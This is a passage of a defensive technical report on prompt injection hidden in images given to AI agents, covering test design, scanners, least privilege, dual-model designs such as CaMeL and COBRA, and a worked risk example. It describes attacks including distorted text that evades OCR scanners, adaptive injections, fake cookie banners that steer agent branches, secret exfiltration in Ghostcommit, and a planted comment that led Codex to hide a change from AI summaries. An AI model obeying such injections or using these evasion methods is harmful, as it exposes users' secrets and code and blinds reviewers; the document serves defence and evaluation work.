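The bound applies only to the image, requests and system that the tester used. An attacker can change the image, and the new version may have a very different success rate.

*AgentCanary* reports a test in which GPT-5.4 had no unsafe outcomes in 181 tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, the upper bound on the unsafe rate would be about 1.6%. When Li and colleagues put the same type of instruction in material that contained nothing relevant to the user's task, the unsafe rate rose to 6.1% (11 of 181). The bound could still be correct for the original test, but it doesn't apply to the changed version.

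An attacker who adapts to the system can succeed more often. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the attack success rate against a browser agent protected by SnapGuard rose from 15.9% to 80.6% when the attacker could revise the page in response to the detector.

Testing more images helps with this. In the earlier example, only 1% of an attacker's candidate images worked, and those worked half the time. A tester who runs one random candidate 300 times would almost certainly see no successes, but a tester who runs 300 different candidates once each has about a 78% chance of seeing at least one.

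A tester can also have a red team revise the harmless image on a test copy of the system, for a fixed number of attempts. The tester then runs the best version on requests the team hasn't seen. A clean result is stronger evidence after these revisions, but it still depends on the team's skill and the number of attempts, so the test record should include both.

### How tests mislead

A test can become out of date even if the model stays the same, because the harness may start opening more files, resize images differently or pass them to the model in another kind of message. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of hidden instructions built around the effect of image size, using detailed scenes such as a pile of clothes. All the main screenshots in *MIRAGE* were 720p, so its results don't show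 what happens at other sizes. The tester should save the image as the model received it and repeat the test whenever the model, harness or image settings change.

Results from another product that uses the same model can make a system look better or worse than it is. Li and colleagues ran eight open models in three harnesses and gave each combination an overall score out of 100 for safety, awareness of the attack and task completion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 in OpenClaw and 43.8 in a harness called Hermes, while GLM-5 scored 62.3 in OpenClaw and 71.7 in Hermes. An operator couldn't have predicted these changes from the averages for the three harnesses, which differed by less than two points. Some of DeepSeek's lower score came from unfinished tasks, which is another reason to score safety and task completion separately.

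A judge that reads only the final answer would have missed the login system in InkJect, and it can also misread a safe session. In *AgentCanary*'s main indirect injection tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 out of 100 for avoiding harm but below 25 for recognising the attack. An answer that doesn't mention an injection can therefore follow either a successful attack or a failed one. The judge also needs the tool log and the state of the files and accounts after the session.

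Even a judge with the full record can make too many mistakes to measure a rare event. Cao and colleagues used a majority vote of three language models, which agreed with people on whether the attack had succeeded in 95% of the cases they checked. If the true success rate were 1% and the judge mislabeled 5% of successful attacks and 5% of failed ones, it would report a success rate of about 6%. Checking whether the file with the random name exists avoids most of these errors.

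Testing each case only once can miss an attack that works some of the time. If an image succeeds in 20% of sessions, one attempt has an 80% chance of missing the attack, while ten independent attempts have about an 11% chance. The tester should repeat every case a few times before repeating any single case more, and should report both the overall success rate and the number of cases with at least one success. If an overall rate of 2% comes from one request in 50 on which the attack always works, the operator may be able to identify and restrict that request.

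## Limiting what a planted image can cause

A planted image does harm only if all six conditions hold, so an operator can stop the attack by reliably preventing any one of them. Few defences are that reliable, and most have drawbacks, usually that the agent can no longer complete some tasks. An operator can intervene where the agent gets its images, just before the model receives an image, or when the model's output becomes an action.

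### At the source

A list of permitted origins restricts the repositories, websites and collections from which the harness will load images. An attacker who can't write to any of those places can't plant an image that the harness will load. The list fails when strangers can write to a permitted place, as with adverts on a trusted website, so its entries have to be narrow. For example, it could permit one project's main branch, which contains only what the maintainers have accepted, instead of all of GitHub, where anyone with a free account can upload an image.

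Pinned copies stop an attacker from replacing an image after someone has reviewed it. After a test in which a malicious library wrote an AGENTS.md file, NVIDIA recommended pinning software dependencies to exact versions, limiting which configuration files agents can read and write, and setting up alerts for unexpected changes. But a pinned project also stops receiving security fixes until someone moves it to a newer version. Each move needs another review, though the reviewer only has to open the images whose Git hashes have changed.

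A review helps only if the reviewer opens the images, as Ghostcommit showed. Even then, the reviewer has to raise the contrast to find faint text and will probably miss a computed perturbation.

The easiest measure is often not to load the image, so that the "fetched" condition isn't met. An agent fixing a database query doesn't need pictures, so the operator can switch off Codex's image-viewing tool or have the harness return only file names. If a later task needs a mock-up, the user can attach that one file. This fails if the operator leaves other routes open, since pictures can also reach the model through PDF pages, notebooks or screenshots of the agent's own work.

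### Before the model receives the image

A common kind of scanner works in two steps. Optical character recognition (OCR) software extracts the text from the image, and then a classifier judges whether that text is an injection. The scanner catches a written instruction only if both steps work:

P(caught) = P(OCR extracts the text) × P(classifier flags it, if extracted)

If OCR extracts 90% of instructions and the classifier flags 80% of those, the scanner catches 72%. If the attacker distorts the letters so that OCR fails, the scanner catches nothing, however good the classifier is. DeepKeep reports that skewing the text or distorting its perspective defeated OCR-based scanning, while the VLM could still read the text. The company gives no rates, but the claim is plausible because VLMs and OCR software are trained to recognize text in different ways.

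An operator can replace the OCR software with a VLM that transcribes the image, ideally the model the agent uses. This adds a model call for every image. The transcribing model may also follow the planted instruction, but if it has no tools, the worst it can do is return a false transcription. Neither OCR nor VLM transcription detects perturbations that contain no text.

#### Classifiers under adaptive attack

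*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against injections in text, so its results apply to the second step of the scanner. It used a fixed attack and an adaptive one. In the adaptive attack, a language model wrote a new injection six times, based on the results of earlier ones. The only feedback it received was how often each injection had succeeded, and it was not told which defence the agent used. The table shows attack success rates on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

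| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Language model that removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on tool calls, plus a model that looks for instructions that conflict with the task | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Without any defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, so the filters helped. But an operator who had tested PIGuard only with the fixed attack would have concluded that it stopped every attack. The closest comparison for images is Zhang and colleagues' test of SnapGuard, described earlier, in which adaptive attacks also did much better.

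The filters failed most often when the user relied on outside content to specify what the agent should do. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the request specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% of cases where the user asked for something like completing every task on an online to-do list. An injection in that list can look like an ordinary item, which makes it hard for the classifier to detect. Users can lower this risk simply by stating what a page should contain instead of telling the agent to follow a guide in the repository.

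#### False alarms

The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of tasks agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model, even without an attack. Ma and colleagues explain that such filters also remove harmless content the agent needs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a detector cut GPT-4o's task completion during attacks from 60.9% to 32.0%.

Because malicious images are rare, even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one image in 10,000 is malicious, and a scanner catches 98% of malicious images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 images, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and probably the malicious one, so a person who checks every alarm would find a real attack about once in 100 checks. If the agent can usually finish its task without the image, it is better for the harness to withhold every flagged image automatically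 and let the user ask for it back.

#### Resizing, re-encoding and previews

Shrinking an image or saving it again with stronger compression can break the "readable" condition, and works best against small text and fragile perturbations. In NVIDIA's traffic-light experiment, a computed patch meant to imitate a sticker was so sensitive to its exact position that NVIDIA thought a real sticker was unlikely to work. However, attackers can design perturbations to survive such changes. Large, plain lettering survives resizing, and settings strong enough to destroy small lettering would also destroy the labels in an ordinary screenshot.

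Because of image-scaling attacks, a scanner has to examine the image after the harness has finished changing it. If the model's provider also resizes images, the operator can shrink them below the provider's size limit first, so that the provider has no reason to change them.

A preview should show the user the exact image that the model will receive, because some text appears only after the image is shrunk. This is easy when a user attaches one picture, but it helps much less with autonomous retrieval, where an agent may open 30 images while nobody is watching. A preview also won't reveal faint text unless it raises the contrast, which matters for models that still follow faint text, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

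#### Labels around outside content

The harness can also label outside content as untrusted before the model receives it. SC Media reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, considers isolating and labelling such content one of the best defences against indirect prompt injection.

However, labels do badly against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside content. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task.

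These measures are still worth having because they are easy to add. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, repeating the user's request raised GPT-4o's task completion during attacks from 60.9% to 69.9%. But an operator shouldn't give an agent more access just because its prompt contains labels.

### At the action

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. It breaks the "permitted" condition in the same way whether the instruction arrived as ordinary text, faint lettering or a perturbation. Results from text attacks therefore carry over to images better for least privilege than for filters.

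A fixed set of permissions has to cover every task the agent might do, so it is usually too broad for any one of them. Progent, one of the ten defences in *AutoDojo*, instead has a language model write a policy for each request, and software then applies that policy to every tool call. The adaptive attack succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, and Progent reduced the share of completed tasks by at most seven percentage points. It balanced security against task completion much better than the two classifiers did.

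Least privilege fails when the user's task needs the same permission as the attack. An agent that pays bills needs access to the payment tool, so a policy that allows payments doesn't stop a payment to the wrong account unless it also restricts the recipient. Similarly, a rule that lets a coding agent edit a file doesn't restrict what it writes there.

#### Secrets and network access

Ghostcommit could steal a project's passwords only because the agent could open the .env file. An operator can run the agent in a container that doesn't include the file, and give it test credentials that work only on a development server. If the agent must use a real service, a separate program can hold the key and add it to approved requests. The agent then can't copy the key, although it can still misuse the service through that program. Credentials that expire after an hour also limit how long a thief can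 use them. The main drawbacks are that all this takes work to set up and that the agent can no longer run some tests itself.

Restricting an agent's network access to a list of approved addresses stops it from sending data to an attacker's server, but data can still leave through an approved service. In Ghostcommit, the stolen secrets were sent out in an ordinary code commit, so any list that included the project's repository would have let them through.

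Stolen data can also leave through the program that displays the agent's answer. If the answer contains the address of an outside image, some programs load that image automatically, and the address can carry stolen data. The request comes from the user's browser or chat window, so restrictions on the agent's container don't apply. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that OWASP's current list of risks covers this route. The display program can prevent this by loading outside images only with permission.

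Network restrictions also do not prevent harmful changes to the user's files. In its AGENTS.md test, NVIDIA had switched off Codex's internet access, but the agent still altered the developer's program.

#### Approval for consequential steps

Requiring a person's approval can break both the "permitted" and "not noticed" conditions. It suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as publishing a site, creating an account or sending a file outside the company. The request has to show what the action will do. If it only names a script, such as "deploy", the user can't tell that the script also creates an administrator account.

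Approval works badly when the harness requests it too often. Suppose an agent needs approval 50 times a day for 240 working days a year, and one of those requests is malicious. The user has to notice one bad request among 12,000. If other restrictions make all but two requests a day unnecessary, the malicious one is among 480.

The evidence that people stop paying attention is mostly indirect, such as the unnoticed public repositories in the Glow Labs case. NVIDIA expects that human review alone won't keep pace as agents write more code, but it gives no measurements to support this. It suggests having security agents check pull requests before people do.

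NVIDIA's own test shows a weakness in that suggestion. The planted AGENTS.md file also made Codex add a code comment asking any AI that summarised the change not to mention the delay. The pull request summary then left it out. The same trick can fool an automated reviewer that reads the attacker's text. It is safer for ordinary software to list the changed files, and for the person to approve from that list rather than from a model's summary.

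### Separating reading from choosing actions

In most agents, one model both reads outside content and chooses the next action. The dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, gives these jobs to two models. Suppose a developer asks for an information page that includes the support email address shown in a repository's diagram. The system would work as follows:

1. A planning model receives the developer's request and a description of the tools, but no outside content. It writes a plan to open the diagram, find the support address and put it on a new page.
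2. A quarantined model looks at the diagram. It has no tools and can only return an answer for the plan to use.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and puts the answer where the plan calls for it.

If the diagram also contains a hidden instruction to add a login system, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but the model can only return text in place of an email address. The plan has no step that creates a login system, so the software won't create one, even if nobody detects the instruction.

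CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, records where each value came from. Its software checks this record against a security policy before each tool call (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). For example, a policy could forbid the agent from sending a private file to an address it found in outside content.

#### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, while the agent completes about as many tasks as before. Later tests in *AutoDojo* also found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it reduced task completion more than any other defence. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the number of completed tasks by at least a quarter on every model, so CaMeL's reduction on those four must have been at least as large.

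*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares several defences on newly generated attacks:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor, a language model that removes injected text | 7.5% | 90% |
| DeBERTa, a classifier | 7.5% | 40% |

Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases. The difference in security between CaMeL and PromptArmor may therefore come from only two attacks, while the difference in completed tasks is too large to be due to chance. PromptArmor looks like the better choice for low-risk work. But the experiment varied the attacks to cover different situations and didn't tune them to defeat each defence, and text filters usually do worst against attacks tuned to defeat them.

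Many of CaMeL's limitations come from planning in advance. If a user asks an agent to follow the installation guide in a repository, the planning model can't plan the steps because it isn't allowed to read the guide.

This is a bigger problem for agents that work from screenshots, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having the planning model prepare for many possible screens. Its plans averaged about 213 lines of code and 40 branches, roughly half of which went unused in any one run.

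They tested the design on 109 tasks that an ordinary agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. With the two models separated, the agent completed 31 of these tasks (28%) on the first try and 62 (57%) in at least one of five tries. The 57% figure applies only if someone can tell which of the five tries succeeded. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

#### How a false value gets through

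The separation stops an image from choosing a tool, but the plan still uses whatever the quarantined model reads. The attacker can exploit this without a hidden instruction. If they change the support address in the diagram to their own, the model reads the diagram correctly, the plan runs as written, and the new page sends customers to the attacker.

CaMeL's record shows that the email address came from an outside image, but not whether it is correct. The policy could stop the attack by accepting only addresses at the company's own domain. A similar rule is harder to write for opening hours or a product description.

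Coding tasks make this worse, because the value may be code. If the plan has the quarantined model write a page that matches the picture, that model can put a login form or a hostile script in the code it returns. The software will save that code even though the planning model didn't specify the form or script.

The operator can limit the damage by restricting what the quarantined model may return. If that model must pick one of 12 prepared layouts, the attacker can at most cause the agent to use the wrong one. The developer then gets a page that only loosely resembles the reference.

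An attacker can also exploit plans that have branches. Web pages often ask visitors to accept cookies, so a plan may include a step that closes this message if it appears. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie message inside an advert. The quarantined model classified it as real, and the agent clicked through to a website that the attacker controlled. The researchers call this branch steering because the attacker adds no action and only influences which planned action the agent takes.

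They then tried two ways of cross-checking the quarantined model. The first compared its answer with the page's code. This caught the fake message in simple picture adverts but not in adverts that had their own code. The second used another model to confirm the answer, but a computed perturbation got past this check too, even with settings that produced many false alarms.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tried restricting the branches instead. Before the agent opens any outside content, the planning model in their system, COBRA, also lists the websites, tools and values that each branch may use. If a sensitive value is missing from the request and no authorised source can supply it, COBRA asks the user. Software then checks each web request and tool call against the list.

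Across 74 test cases, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one using the dual-model pattern alone. None succeeded against COBRA in the full set of 199 test cases. COBRA was 97% as useful as the plain dual-model system, which is less useful than an unrestricted agent. It also raised false alarms in four of 138 harmless cases.

The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if it breaks the restrictions in force at that point, so zero successful attacks doesn't rule out attacks that insert a false value the restrictions allow. The restrictions are also looser when COBRA has no approved description of what a website can do, because it then checks only which sites the agent contacts. Even so, the result shows that an operator can block most branch steering by deciding in advance where each branch may lead.

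### Whether training or restrictions should carry the weight

In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. Prompt injection (LLM01:2026) is still first. As Eric notes in his iThome tutorial, the entry now covers instructions in images, audio and video as well as in documents, tool results and memory.

The previous edition, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, called for more research into defences specific to multimodal input. In a passage of the new edition that Invicti quotes, OWASP instead tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

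Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* takes this further and argues that a model can't be responsible for limiting the damage from its own mistakes. Mend.io sells security tools that work outside the model, so it has an interest in this conclusion. NVIDIA, which develops both models and security tools, similarly advises developers who handle untrusted images to consider how well the rest of the system would cope with unexpected output.

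There is good evidence that training a model to resist injections is not enough on its own. Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they tested, three of which rely on training against known attacks. Most of the 12 failed more than 90% of the time, although most of their designers had reported failure rates near zero. In *The Devil is in the Context*, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against SecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist injections, which was the same rate as for the system with no defence.

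Training, however, has made attacks much harder without the drawbacks of a design like CaMeL. Anthropic's published figures, given earlier, improved from one model to the next. In *AutoDojo*, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. Restricting an agent also requires a clear statement of what it should do, which users often can't give because they want the agent to work that out.

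OWASP classified 6,639 incidents involving language models, and based on those alone, prompt injection would have fallen out of its top ten. According to Invicti, OWASP takes the low count as a sign that defences are working, but attacks that nobody noticed or reported would also produce a low count.

The best defense seems to depend on the harmful action. If the task doesn't require that action, as with reading passwords or creating an account, restrictions outside the model should be the main defense, because they still work when the model is fooled. If the action closely resembles the task, as with adding a few extra lines of code, a restriction can't block one without blocking the other. The outcome then depends on how well the model resists and whether anyone reviews the result.

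Chu's survey makes a more general argument for using several kinds of defence, based on a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack at another. This is a little too strong in practice, since defenders can see from a log of tool calls that a model followed an instruction in an image. But it describes Ghostcommit well, because checks on text missed an instruction in an image there.

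### The measures applied to one task

Suppose developers run 10,000 sessions in which an agent builds an information page from a public repository that contains a planted image. All the numbers in this example are invented. The agent opens the image in 20% of sessions, its text stays readable in 90% of those, and the model tries to carry out the instruction in it in 10% of those, or 180 sessions. At first, the agent can edit the whole project and read its secrets file, so nothing blocks those attempts.

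The table shows how many sessions remain affected for three possible payloads as the operator adds measures one by one.

| Measure added | Login system | Stolen secrets | Hostile script in the new page |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Pinned commit and image review, but the reviewer misses the image | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Agent opens images only when the request calls for one | 36 | 36 | 36 |
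| Image scanner, but the attacker has found text that it misses | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Secrets file kept out of the agent's container | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Edits confined to the new page's folder | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Developer reviews the page's code before publication | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The table assumes that both the review and the scanner miss the image, so neither reduces the numbers shown. If either had caught it, every number after that check would be zero, because all 10,000 sessions use the same image. Both checks are worth having, but an operator shouldn't rely on them against an attacker who can buy the same scanner and test images on it.

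Opening fewer images cuts the fetch rate from 20% to 4%, which lowers every number to a fifth of its value, but the agent may copy the project's layout less closely. Keeping the secrets file away from the agent completely blocks the second payload, as long as the agent can't reach another copy.

Confining the agent's edits to one folder stops the login system, which would need server code and a user database elsewhere in the project. The harness has to apply the limit to shell commands as well as to its file-editing tool, or the agent could use the shell to edit files outside the folder. An attacker who expects this limit would choose the hostile script, which fits inside the page the developer asked for. Restricting the agent's network access wouldn't stop this script either, because it runs later, in visitors' browsers.

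In this example, the developer finds three-quarters of the scripts during review, which leaves nine affected sessions out of 10,000. The result depends heavily on the reviewer. A short page that needs no scripts is easy to check, and the operator could have software reject every script in it. If the page needs scripts, the reviewer has to read them.

The operator could remove the remaining nine by using a quarantined model that looks at the diagram and returns only the name of a prepared layout. The diagram could then no longer add code to the page. If the page also takes its support address from the diagram, a false address would still get through, and the developer would have to check it against a source outside the repository.
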